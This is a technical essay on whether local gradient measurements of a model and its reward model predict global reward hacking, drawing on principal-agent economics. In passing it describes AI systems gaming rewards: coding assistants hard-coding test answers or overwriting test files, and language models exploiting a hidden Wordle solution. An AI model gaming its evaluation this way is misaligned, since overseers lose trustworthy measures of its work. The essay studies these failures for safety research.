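# When local gradient analysis of a trained model predicts its global behaviour under a proxy reward

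## What a local analysis measures and what it is asked to predict

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring function rates it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make highly rated outputs more likely. The model's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its outputs, usually a probability for each possible output. The score is nearly always a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the *true reward*, which is what the designers want. For example, the designers of a chat assistant want honest and useful answers, but they train it with a reward model, a second network fitted to people's judgements of earlier answers. The designers of a coding assistant want correct programs, but they score its programs with a finite set of tests. Nobody can write down the true reward in full for tasks like these, so experiments use a stronger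 evaluator or a ground-truth check in its place.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the gap with a cleaning robot. The true reward is one point for each of three rooms cleaned, while the proxy gives a point only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both rewards, and cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. A learner that switches from the second policy to the first therefore gains proxy reward and loses true reward. The paper calls a pair of rewards "hackable" whenever two such policies exist. If the proxy also gives a point for the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal.

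A *local analysis* measures which small changes in the current model's behaviour would raise the proxy reward, and how that behaviour would shift if the reward changed slightly. Its main appeal is that it takes less compute than the proper test of a reward model, which is to train a language model on it and evaluate the result. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls that process "prohibitively expensive", and a designer with ten candidate rewards would need ten such runs. A gradient at the current model takes one backward pass through the network per batch of data, which gives the slopes for all parameters at once. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proposes using such gradients before deployment to rank dimensions of quality by a distortion index, which is the weight the agent acts on divided by the weight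 the designer gives.

### A curve with two peaks

Suppose that one number, x, describes a coding assistant's whole policy by measuring how far it tailors its programs to the particular tests that score them. Suppose also that the proxy reward is P(x) = −3x⁴ + 28x³ − 84x² + 96x, a formula made up for this example.

| x | Proxy reward | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96 | −168 |
| 1 | 37 | 0 | −36 |
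| 2 | 32 | 0 | 24 |
| 3 | 45 | 24 | 12 |
| 4 | 64 | 0 | −72 |
| 5 | 5 | −144 | −228 |

At x = 1 the assistant writes ordinary programs and takes some care over the cases the tests cover. Around x = 2 it adds special cases that conflict with each other, and the score drops. At x = 4 it returns the answers the tests expect instead of writing an ordinary program.

The *gradient* is the slope of the objective. With many parameters, it is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. The *first-order condition* requires that no infinitesimal permitted change raise the objective, which away from any boundary means that the gradient is zero. A position that satisfies this condition is a *stationary point*. This curve has three stationary points, two at peaks and one at the floor of a valley, at x = 2. *Curvature*, the rate at which the slope changes,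 distinguishes the peaks from the valley because it is negative at the peaks and positive in the valley.

An objective is *concave* if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph. A concave objective has no separate peaks, so every stationary point is a global maximum. P is not concave, since a line from one peak to the other passes over the valley. A model at x = 1 is at a local maximum, because the gradient there is zero and the curvature is negative, but it would score more than its current 37 at any x between about 2.61 and 4.72. A jump into that range is a *non-local deviation*, a change of behaviour too large for the gradient to describe.

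More precise measurement at x = 1 would not reveal the problem. The curve 37 − 18(x − 1)² has the same height, slope and curvature as P at that point, and it is concave, with its only peak there. At x = 4 its value is −125, while P's is 64. An analyst who has only those three measurements at x = 1 cannot tell the two curves apart. To establish that the objective is concave, the analyst needs either an argument about its form or measurements farther from x = 1.

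### Three predictions

Analysts ask local measurements to support three different predictions, which are easy to run together.

The *stationary-point prediction* is that if no small change raises the proxy reward, no change does. It is right at x = 4 and wrong at x = 1. A simulation in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows a near-failure of the same kind. One output earned a reward of 1, another earned 0.8, and all the rest earned −1. When the starting policy made the 0.8 output much more likely than the best one, gradient ascent concentrated probability on the 0.8 output and stalled. The stall lasted longer when the best output was rarer at the start. The gradient almost vanishes once a policy concentrates on a single output, so measuring it during the stall would have suggested that optimisation had finished.

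The *initial-slope prediction* is that because a little optimisation on the proxy has raised the true reward, a lot will raise it further. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training or selection has pushed the policy towards high proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern from earlier experiments in which both rewards rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. They also prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two order policies identically or one of them is constant. The theorem shows only that some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, not that training would ever make that change. Still, it means that the form of the proxy alone gives no general guarantee against such a change.

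The *response prediction* takes the effect of a small change in the reward, or in the model's capability, and scales it up to a large change. Wang and Huang state that, for nonlinear rewards, their distortion index holds only locally around the equilibrium. They also conjecture, without a full proof, that above some level of capability an agent begins to spend resources on degrading the evaluation. Measurements below that level would not show this as a trend. In the study by Shang and colleagues, the size of the change in reward was a poor guide to the size of the response. Lowering the reward of the 0.8 output to −1 in their simulation sent training directly towards the best output, but they also prove that changing the reward of a sufficiently improbable output hardly alters training.

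None of these predictions implies another, as three small cases show. Suppose a policy has a single parameter x, the proxy reward is 20x − x² and the true reward is 6x − x². Training starts at x = 0, and the designers are considering a bonus of s per unit of x.

Suppose the dial cannot go past 11. The proxy is concave with its peak at x = 10, so the stationary-point prediction holds. The true reward rises at first, peaks at x = 3 and falls to −40 by x = 10, so the initial-slope prediction fails. A bonus of 1 moves the proxy's peak by half a unit, so a bonus of 10 should move it by five. But the dial can move only one unit, from 10 to 11, so the response prediction also fails.

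Suppose instead that the dial has no stop, and that there is also an exploit that scores 500 on the proxy but can't be reached by turning the dial. A learner that increases its proxy score by turning the dial moves by s/2 in response to a bonus of any size s. This shift is exactly proportional to the bonus, so the response prediction holds. The true reward still falls to −40, and the stationary point at x = 10 scores only 100 on the proxy, compared with 500 for the exploit.

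The remaining case uses the two-peaked curve again, with the true reward equal to P. Every gain on the proxy is then a true gain, so the initial-slope prediction holds however strong the optimisation is. A model at x = 1 still scores below the maximum. Based on the curvature there, a bonus of s per unit of x should shift the nearby peak by s/36, which is about right for a bonus of 1. For a bonus of 8, the same rule gives x = 1.22, but the nearby peak disappears once the bonus exceeds roughly 7.6, and gradient ascent moves to about x = 4.10 instead.

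### Which learner the condition describes

The first-order condition can describe a training process that adjusts parameters or a trained model that searches among actions while it answers. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and a trained network that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They warn that safety properties of the base optimizer may not carry over to the mesa-optimizer.

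On the two-peaked curve, gradient ascent from x = 0, in small steps and without noise, climbs to x = 1 and stays there. A model that lists candidate plans, estimates the score of each and picks the highest can go straight to x = 4 because it doesn't have to pass through the valley.

Similarly, training moves slowly towards outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. Shang and colleagues analysed a simplified policy with a single prompt and compared training on a proxy with training on the true reward, where the two rewards differed only on outputs that were very improbable at the start. The two trained policies stayed close together because each output's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its current probability, even when the gradient is exact. A proxy can therefore over-reward an exploit for a long time without training moving towards it. However, the maximum initial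 probability for which the proof holds shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The proof also doesn't cover a model that finds the exploit by reasoning about the task.

Ordinary gradient training can produce a network that searches on its own, comparing distant alternatives. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no explicit model of the game, but simple classifiers applied to its activations could recover where it would later push each box. In one position, the recovered plan first followed an appealing but infeasible route, then changed to a longer one that worked. When the researchers altered the plan inside the network, its play changed accordingly.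 The network was small, and it searched for solutions to a puzzle rather than for flaws in a reward.

Language models can also explore through their context, the text available to them when they answer. *COBALT* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking during training from in-context reward hacking, which needs no change to the parameters. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played runs of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game. Their memory persisted between games, and the solution was hidden where they could find it. Three of the five models exploited it. They often needed several games to discover the exploit, and after using it once they almost always used it again. This makes behaviour hard to forecast in much the same way as a planner of the Sokoban kind would, because the models discover the exploit after the analyst has measured the parameters, although the experiment does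 not establish that they contain such a planner.

A model that searches chooses according to whatever objective it acquired in training, which need not be the proxy. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and the two are indistinguishable in training until a blue door appears. An analyst who differentiates the proxy to predict such a model's behaviour assumes that the model's objective matches the proxy.

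### Concave in which variables

Whether an objective is concave depends on the variables that describe the policy. Take a model with two possible outputs, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and let p be the probability of the better one. The expected reward is p, which is a straight line and therefore concave. But a network computes a logit z and converts it to a probability by p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The same expected reward plotted against z is an S-shaped curve, convex below p = 0.5 and concave above it.

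*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that expected reward can be non-concave in the logits even for a single choice among a few outputs. One of its examples has rewards of 5, 4 and 4. If the policy gives these outputs probabilities of 0.02, 0.48 and 0.50, its expected reward is 4.02, almost a point below the maximum, but the gradient in the logits has a length of only about 0.024. Anyone who used a small gradient as the test for near-optimality would wrongly accept this policy.

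In tasks with several steps, expected reward is not concave even as a function of the action probabilities. Suppose a reward of 1 requires the right action at two successive steps, taken with probabilities p and q. The expected reward is pq, which is 0 at p = q = 0 and 1 at p = q = 1. At p = q = 1/2 it is 1/4, whereas a concave function would be at least 1/2. Both slopes are zero at p = q = 0, so the worst policy is a stationary point. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves non-concavity for both action probabilities and logits. Expected reward is linear, however, in the policy's visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, because it is the sum of those counts multiplied by the rewards.

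A stationary point can be globally optimal even when the objective is not concave in the parameters. *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) uses "hidden convexity". Roughly, if small parameter changes can produce every small permitted change in the visit counts, then a point that is stationary in the parameters is also stationary in the counts. If the objective is also concave in the counts, that point is globally optimal. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) relies on a related property, gradient dominance, which makes every stationary point globally optimal without requiring concavity. Restricted policies may have neither property. According to *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), when a policy computes its logits as a linear function of a limited set of features, gradient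 ascent is not guaranteed to reach the best policy, even in a one-step task.

A local analysis should therefore describe the space in which the learner moves. For a training process, this is the space of network parameters, and for a model that searches while it answers, it is the set of plans the model compares. In Wang and Huang, the agent's problem is strictly concave in the effort it divides among dimensions of quality, which determines where an agent free to choose any division would end up. To apply this result to a network trained by gradient ascent, an analyst must also show that small parameter changes can produce every small reallocation of effort.

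## Measuring the local quantities in a trained model

Wang and Huang's procedure starts with a list of the dimensions of quality that matter for a task, such as correctness, readability and security for a coding assistant. For each dimension, the analyst needs the designer's weight w, which comes from expert scores or people's choices between outputs, and the reward model's weight r. Wang and Huang propose computing r by automatic differentiation, the method used to compute gradients in ordinary training. If the reward model's internals are inaccessible, they propose perturbing the outputs and recording how the score changes. The analyst also needs the alignment gap λ, which ranges from 0, where the agent acts entirely on the designer's weights, to 1, where it acts entirely on the score.

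The distortion index of a measured dimension is D = λr/w + (1 − λ). For a dimension outside the evaluation, it is 1 − λ. The analyst ranks the dimensions by D, treating a high value as a risk of over-investment and a low value as a risk of neglect. The analyst adds monitoring or adjusts the reward model where the risk is greatest.

This procedure needs a loose definition of "measured", in which a dimension counts if changing it moves the score. Wang and Huang argue at one point that a single overall score supplies only one dimension of feedback, however many qualities influence it. Under that stricter definition, nearly everything is unmeasured and there is no list of r values to compute.

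### Why unmeasured dimensions lose effort

In the model behind the index, an agent divides a fixed budget B of effort among the dimensions. Effort eᵢ on dimension i produces quality g(eᵢ), with diminishing returns and a very steep first return, so that no dimension with a positive weight gets nothing. The agent maximises

a₁g(e₁) + a₂g(e₂) + … subject to e₁ + e₂ + … = B,

where aᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured dimension and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one. The first-order condition is aᵢg′(eᵢ) = μ for every dimension. Here g′ is the slope of g, and μ, the budget multiplier, is the gain from one more unit of budget. If aᵢg′(eᵢ) were higher for one dimension than for another, the agent could gain by moving a little effort towards it.

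The designer's ideal division satisfies the same condition with w in place of a, and with its own multiplier μ₀. Since D is a/w, dividing one condition by the other gives

g′(eᵢ) / g′(ideal eᵢ) = (μ/μ₀) / Dᵢ.

The slope g′ falls as effort rises, so a dimension receives more than its ideal effort exactly when its D exceeds μ/μ₀. Both divisions use the same budget, so the dimensions cannot all gain or all lose effort, and the cutoff μ/μ₀ must lie between the lowest and highest D. An unmeasured dimension has D = 1 − λ, and a measured dimension can have a lower D only if its r is negative. Unmeasured dimensions therefore lose effort whenever λ is above zero, no r is negative and at least one r is positive.

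The underlying result comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), in which the economists Holmström and Milgrom studied an employee who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Higher pay for the measured tasks draws attention away from the others. If the employer cannot measure an important task at all, a flat wage can be better than performance pay. One of their examples is a teacher paid by pupils' test scores, who has a reason to neglect whatever the tests leave out. Wang and Huang apply this to AI and add that a reward model, unlike an employee's motives, is a known function whose weights an analyst can compute.

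### A worked example with three dimensions

Suppose effort e produces quality √e on each dimension, the budget is 3, and the designer gives every dimension a weight of 1. Let λ = 0.5. The reward model gives the first two dimensions weights of 5 and 1.2 and does not measure the third.

| Dimension | w | r | D | Effort | Ideal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.58 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.35 | 1 |
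| 3 | 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.07 | 1 |

The slope of √e is 1/(2√e), so the first-order condition makes effort proportional to a². The squares are 9, 1.21 and 0.25, and dividing the budget in those proportions gives the efforts in the table. Total quality falls from 3 to about 2.46.

Dimension 2 has a D above 1 but is not over-invested, which contradicts Corollary 1(b) in the March 2026 version of the paper. The reward model gives more weight to this dimension than the designer does, but it overweights dimension 1 by far more, and the two draw on the same budget. The correct cutoff for D is the ratio of the two multipliers, μ/μ₀, which here is about 0.934/0.5, or 1.87. With square-root production and equal designer's weights, this cutoff equals the root mean square of the three indices. Dimension 2 would gain effort only if its r rose above about 3.3.

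This correction doesn't change the ranking by D, but an analyst who flagged only dimensions with D below 1 would miss one that loses 65% of its effort. Negative weights also matter, because if r were (0.2, −0.5) instead of (5, 1.2), the unmeasured dimension would receive about 1.12 units of effort, more than its ideal.

Comparing D with 1 is also unsafe because reward models have no common unit. Nadaf (2026) compared two open reward models in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting such models. The typical score gap between a preferred and a rejected answer was 4 to 10 units for Skywork-Reward and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. Even if both models had the same relative priorities, raw slopes would tend to put D above 1 for Skywork-Reward and leave it close to 1 − λ for ArmoRM. In Wang and Huang's model, doubling every r while halving λ/(1 − λ) leaves the division of effort unchanged, so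 we cannot separate λ from the scale of the reward by observing effort. Comparing D with μ/μ₀ avoids the problem because both change by the same factor.

### When the weights are not constant

So far each r and w has been constant because both rewards are linear in quality. The global claim also assumes that production is separable (effort on one dimension does not affect quality on another) and strictly concave (returns diminish). With positive weights, these assumptions make the agent's objective strictly concave, so its stationary point is the best division of effort.

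For nonlinear rewards, Wang and Huang replace r with the slope of the score at the equilibrium and w with the slope of the true reward there, so their index holds only locally. The equilibrium is where the agent ends up after optimisation, but an analyst working before training can measure slopes only at the current model.

Suppose that, in the example, dimension 1 instead earns a score of 10 ln(1 + q) for quality q, rather than 5q, and that the model starts from the ideal division. At q = 1 the slope is still 5, so the analyst computes D = 3. As the agent moves effort into dimension 1, the slope falls to about 3.9 at the equilibrium, which gives D = 2.46. Dimension 1 ends with 2.42 units of effort instead of 2.58, and the cutoff is 1.58 instead of 1.87. The forecast overestimates the size of the change but gets its direction right, because this reward is still concave. A reward with a convex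 stretch, such as a bonus for passing a threshold, can give the objective more than one peak.

If the true reward is also nonlinear, the corrected cutoff no longer holds exactly. The first-order condition for the ideal division uses slopes measured at that division, while the index uses slopes measured at the equilibrium, and the two can be far apart.

Separability can also fail, sometimes in a way that helps. Wang and Huang note that effort on a measured dimension may also improve an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. In the original linear example, suppose that each unit of quality on dimension 1 adds 0.3 units on dimension 3. The agent then spends slightly less effort directly on dimension 3, but quality there is 0.74 instead of 0.27. The index predicts where effort goes, so an analyst who cares about the harm must also measure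 quality.

### Estimating r from changes to the text

Automatic differentiation does not give r directly, because the network has no input for a feature such as honesty and a text cannot be made 0.01 units more honest. One solution is to rewrite whole responses to add or remove a feature, then compare the scores. The difference measures the effect of a finite change, so it gives the slope only if the reward is linear over that range.

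Simply comparing existing responses that have a feature with those that lack it would take less work, but correlated features distort the result. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel and scored them with a reward model that dislikes typos. Starting with a vowel should have almost no effect on the score, yet the simple comparison showed a penalty for it that grew with the number of typos.

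Rewriting each review once did not solve the problem, because the language model that did the rewriting also corrected the typos. Reber and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite each result again to restore the original feature value, and compared the two rewritten versions. Both were free of typos, and the estimated effect stayed near zero. They prove that this double rewriting is unbiased if the side effects of rewriting do not depend on which way the feature changes, and if their contribution to the reward adds to that of the feature. On real reward models, comparing the originals with single rewrites gave much larger effects for length than double rewriting did, so some reported length bias may come from the measurement. The method needs only reward scores, and rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

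Correlation can also give the reward model the wrong weights. A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contained a hidden factor that made answers both better and longer, while people's preferences depended only on the quality of the content. A reward model fitted by regression, with only a noisy measure of content, gave length a weight of about 0.53. Padding an answer would raise its score under this model, so an accurate method should report that weight. But the designer's weight on length is zero, so computing D would require dividing by zero. For such features the analyst can use a = λr + (1 − λ)w, which stays finite.

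*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) measured how five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness) relate to both human and reward-model preferences. It used double rewriting to exaggerate each feature and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the features, the correlation with preference was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. This suggests that the two weights can differ in sign, but it does not give an r/w of −3, because a correlation measures how consistently a feature goes with preference, not how much reward it brings. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for list structure.

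The same approach works for evaluators whose gradients are inaccessible. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges by having them choose between responses. The models chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Such preference rates show the direction of a bias, but using them as r also requires a model of choice.

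### Gradients inside the reward model

An analyst with access to the network can look for the feature in its internal activations. A typical reward model computes a list of numbers, its final hidden state, and multiplies it by a fixed weight vector to produce the score. Apart from a normalisation step, that vector is the gradient of the score with respect to the final hidden state. Nadaf estimated a direction for each of six concepts by averaging the differences between paired texts, then added multiples of each direction to the hidden state. In Skywork-Reward, the score rose almost linearly, by about 1.0 for each unit of the "agreement" direction added.

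The straight line is weaker evidence than it appears because the library by default adds the direction at the final layer, where only the normalisation and the linear scoring step remain, so a nearly linear response is expected. Across the six concepts, the measured slope divided by the direction's alignment with the weight vector was always between 2.8 and 3.0. The intervention therefore added little to what the weight vector already showed, and it did not establish how the score responds when the text itself contains more agreement.

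Texts that flattered the user gave the opposite sign in the same model. The effect size, which is the mean score difference divided by its standard deviation, was −5.82. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. This may be right, but the probe used only two pairs of texts. An ordinary 95% confidence interval therefore extends about nine standard deviations on either side of the mean and includes zero. The library's documentation recommends at least 30 pairs per dimension.

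A network that computes its score linearly in the last step can still be nonlinear everywhere else. Nadaf split each score into the contributions of 64 components, then replaced the components one at a time and measured how much the score changed. The size of a component's contribution did not predict the effect of replacing it, and the average rank correlation between the two was −0.26 in Skywork-Reward and −0.03 in ArmoRM. In one example, the last layers made the largest contributions, but replacing components in the first layers had the largest effects. Each correlation came from a single pair of texts, so the exact values mean little, but the results give reason not to use a linear breakdown to predict the effect of an intervention.

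The weights also depend on the prompts. ArmoRM mixes 19 objectives in proportions that change with the prompt, so no single vector describes the model. *BiasReducer* (2026) likewise starts from the observation that a reward model relies on features to different degrees in different datasets. An analyst should estimate r on prompts and responses like those the model will see in training, and repeat the estimate as the responses change.

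### Gradients from sampled responses

Computing the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters requires the policy to be differentiable, but not the reward. If R(y) is the reward for response y and π(y) is the response's probability, the gradient is the average of R(y) times the gradient of log π(y), over responses drawn from the policy. This formula does not include a gradient of R, so it works for a pass/fail test suite, even though the suite itself has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

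This gradient points in the direction in which training would first move the parameters. To see how that would affect readability or security, the analyst takes a small step along the gradient and measures those qualities again. For a policy free to reweight its responses directly, the initial change in a quality is the covariance between that quality and the score. The measured change depends on what the policy can easily change as well as on what raises the reward model's score, so it need not match the r values from rewriting.

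A gradient estimated from sampled responses can be zero even when the true gradient is not. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training runs in which a small language model produced groups of eight answers to each question. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. Those groups gave almost no usable signal, because the method learns from differences within a group. The problem is most serious for rare exploits. If the policy produces an exploit once in a thousand responses, the analyst needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

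Errors in w also matter. With 100 human judgements per feature, a preference rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Because D is calculated by dividing by w, it becomes unstable for the dimensions people care about least, and a dimension near the cutoff can easily be misclassified.

### From the reward model to the trained policy

The index still needs λ, but Wang and Huang's published steps don't include a way to estimate it. An analyst could infer it from behaviour. In the worked example, the efforts on dimensions 1 and 2 imply λ = 0.5 once r, w and the production function are known. Those efforts cannot then be used to test the index, so the test would have to use dimension 3 or a new training run.

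*Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a study of how to detect whether a developer has trained on private documents, provides some evidence on how strongly a reward model's bias reaches the policy. The researchers trained a reward model to prefer one kind of response whenever a trigger document was present. The preference measured about 0.5 in the reward model on both of their datasets, but only 0.08 and 0.12 in the trained policy, or 17–23% of its strength in the reward model. They attribute the loss to the penalty that keeps a policy close to its reference policy. The fraction that remains would change with the strength of the penalty and the length of training, so it is not λ. If every dimension lost the same fraction, the ranking by r/w would still hold, but an experiment with one planted preference cannot show whether the loss is uniform.

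Wang and Huang report no experiment and leave the validation of their predictions to future work. Nadaf's library includes a "distortion index" based on their paper, but this version scores how well a set of probes covers each dimension. It uses neither w nor λ, and it gives neglected dimensions high values where Wang and Huang's index gives them low ones. As a direct test, Nadaf proposes leaving one dimension out of a reward model's evaluation, computing the index, training a policy on the reward model and checking whether that dimension deteriorates. Nadaf lists this among the experiments not yet run.

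*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) separates prompts on which a reward model favours sycophantic answers from those on which it does not, and compares the policy's behaviour before and after training within each group. This design tests only whether the measured gap predicts the direction of change. Wang and Huang also claim to predict severity. Testing that would require several dimensions with different values of D and a comparison of how far each one moved.

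Even a successful test would cover only part of reward hacking. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists under-investment in unmeasured dimensions separately from exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests and tampering with the evaluation environment, and it warns against pooling them into one rate. D has a value only for dimensions that the analyst has listed. If an assistant overwrites its test file, that action may not be on the list, and no estimate of r for correctness or readability would reveal it.

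## Checking a stationary point when the learner divides effort

A reward given only for passing a threshold violates Wang and Huang's assumption of diminishing returns, so the first-order condition may no longer identify the agent's best division of effort. Economists found the same problem in employment contracts, and since the 1970s they have worked out conditions under which a stationary point can be treated as the agent's best choice.

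In their standard problem, an employer cannot observe how hard an employee works. The employee chooses an effort level a, which changes the probabilities of an outcome y, such as monthly sales, and the employer pays according to y. The employee's expected utility is

U(a) = ∫ v(y) f(y|a) dy − c(a),

where v(y) is the utility of the pay for outcome y, f(y|a) is the probability density of y at effort a, and c(a) is the cost of effort. A learner with a fixed budget faces a similar problem. Its cost c(a) is what the same effort would have earned on other dimensions, and if returns there diminish, each further unit withdrawn costs more than the last.

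The employer chooses a pay schedule and an intended level of effort, subject to two constraints. The employee must get at least the *reservation utility*, which is what the best alternative to the job would provide. The intended effort must also give the employee at least as much utility as any other level of effort, which means infinitely many inequalities when effort is continuous. The *first-order approach* replaces these inequalities with the single equation U′(a) = 0, which makes the best pay schedule easy to derive. Nearly all the early work assumed that this replacement was valid, as Azevedo and Wolff recount in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025). They quote Holmström's 1979 paper, a founding work of the field, in which he expresses regret at leaving the question of validity open.

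### Mirrlees's counterexample

Mirrlees (1999), in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, a paper that had circulated since 1975, showed that the agent's first-order condition does not always lead to the right solution. Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*, restate his counterexample, which has no noise and no wages. In slightly different notation, the designer chooses a number b, and the agent then chooses the action a that maximises

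b·e^(−(a+1)²) + e^(−(a−1)²).

This curve has a peak of height about b near a = −1 and another of height about 1 near a = 1. The designer wants b close to 2 and a close to 1, and the designer's loss is (b − 2)² + (a − 1)².

| | b | a | Designer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order approach's solution | 1.99 | 0.895 | 0.01 |
| Agent's actual choice at that b | 1.99 | −0.98 | 3.92 |
| True optimum | 1 | 0.957 | 1.00 |

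At b = 1.99 the agent gets about 1.04 at the nearby peak and 2.01 at the distant one, so it moves there. The designer's best choice is b = 1, where the two peaks are equally high and the right-hand one is still optimal for the agent. The first-order approach would not list this optimum as a candidate, because if we follow only the right-hand peak, raising b above 1 still reduces the designer's loss.

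The point a = 0.895 is a true local maximum for the agent, with a curvature of about −1.26, so checking the curvature would not have helped. *A general solution method for moral hazard problems* (Ke and Ryan, 2018) gives a simpler example where it would have. There the agent maximises −ba − (a² − 1)² and the designer maximises ba − 2a². The first-order approach has two mirror-image solutions, one of which is b = 1.5 and a = 0.5. The agent's curvature there is +1, so the supposed best response is a local minimum. The designer expects 0.25 but gets about −4.4 when the agent moves to a ≈ −1.15, whereas the best attainable result is −2.

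Mirrlees's remedy was to restore some of the discarded inequalities. Each of these "no-jump constraints" requires the intended action to be at least as good as one particular alternative. It is hard to know which alternatives to include, and Ke and Ryan note that there was no general procedure for listing them. Azevedo and Wolff's algorithm searches for the most profitable deviation, adds the constraint against it, and repeats until it finds none.

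### Conditions that make the objective concave

Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, called the approach "generally invalid" and identified two conditions that together make it valid.

Under the *monotone likelihood ratio property*, a better outcome is always at least as strong a sign of hard work as a worse one. Let ℓ(y) be the derivative of f(y|a) with respect to effort a, divided by f(y|a). This is the proportional change in the probability of outcome y when effort rises slightly. The property requires that ℓ(y) never fall as y rises.

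*Convexity of the distribution function* requires F(y|a), the probability that the outcome is no better than y given effort a, to be convex in a for every y. In other words, effort must have diminishing returns in the probability of exceeding any given outcome.

The likelihood ratio property ensures that better outcomes earn more. In the simplified problem with a risk-neutral employer, the best pay schedule satisfies

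1 / (marginal utility of pay at y) = A + Bℓ(y)

for two constants A and B, as long as no minimum wage applies. Marginal utility falls as pay rises, so if B is positive, pay rises with ℓ(y), and therefore with y. Kirkegaard (2017), in *A unifying approach to incentive compatibility in moral hazard problems*, notes that Jewitt proved B to be positive without assuming that the first-order approach is valid, so the argument is not circular.

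The rest is integration by parts. Suppose that outcomes lie between a worst value y₀ and a best value y₁, neither of which depends on effort. Since F is 0 at y₀ and 1 at y₁,

U(a) = v(y₁) − ∫ v′(y) F(y|a) dy − c(a).

Differentiating twice with respect to effort gives

U″(a) = −∫ v′(y) F_aa(y|a) dy − c″(a),

where F_aa is the second derivative of F in a. The likelihood ratio property makes v′ non-negative, convexity makes F_aa non-negative, and the cost of effort is convex. So U″ is never positive, U is concave, and any stationary point is a global maximum. The employer's simplified problem permits every pay schedule and interior effort level that the original permits, and some others. If its solution also satisfies the original constraints, it must be the original solution too.

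We can also read the formula by treating a pay schedule as a sum of small bonuses, one for passing each level of y. If the chance of earning each bonus has diminishing returns in effort, so does expected pay.

Both conditions hold for a coding assistant that writes several programs and submits the best one, if the programs' qualities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the assistant writes *a* programs, the probability that the submission's quality is at most *y* is F(*y*|*a*) = *yᵃ*, which is convex in *a*. The chance that its quality exceeds 0.9 is 10% with one program, 19% with two and 27% with three, so each additional program adds less than the one before.

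Normal noise breaks the convexity condition, which requires diminishing returns to effort. Suppose the outcome equals effort plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the bar is at 1. The chance of clearing the bar is 0.1% at an effort of 0.4, 6.7% at 0.7 and 50% at 1. These three measurements refute diminishing returns because the chance at 0.7, the midpoint, is below the average of the other two. The likelihood ratio property still holds here, so it does not guarantee diminishing returns on its own. No finite set of measurements could prove diminishing returns at every effort level.

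Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, considered the convexity condition unsatisfactory and noted that Rogerson's conditions do not justify the approach when the employer observes more than one relevant signal. For a single signal, Jewitt replaced the convexity of F with the convexity of its running total, the integral of F from the worst outcome up to any level b. This weaker condition requires v(y) to be concave as well as increasing, so that each further improvement in the outcome adds less utility. A second integration by parts then shows that U is concave. Normal noise satisfies the weaker convexity condition at every effort level, but v is not concave under a pass/fail reward or a wage that stays at zero up to some outcome and then rises.

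*Two New Conditions Supporting the First-Order Approach to Multisignal Principal-Agent Problems* (Conlon, 2009) extended both lines of argument to several signals. Its extension of Rogerson's condition uses sets of results that you cannot leave by improving a signal, such as "both grades are at least B", and requires the probability of landing in every such set to be concave in effort. Kirkegaard reports Conlon's observation that this condition must fail once there are enough independent signals of the same kind. For example, averaging 25 independent readings, each with noise of 1, reduces the noise to 0.2. The chance that the average clears a bar then climbs steeply once effort gets near the level needed, which violates concavity. A longer test suite with a pass mark therefore measures effort better but makes the first-order condition less trustworthy.

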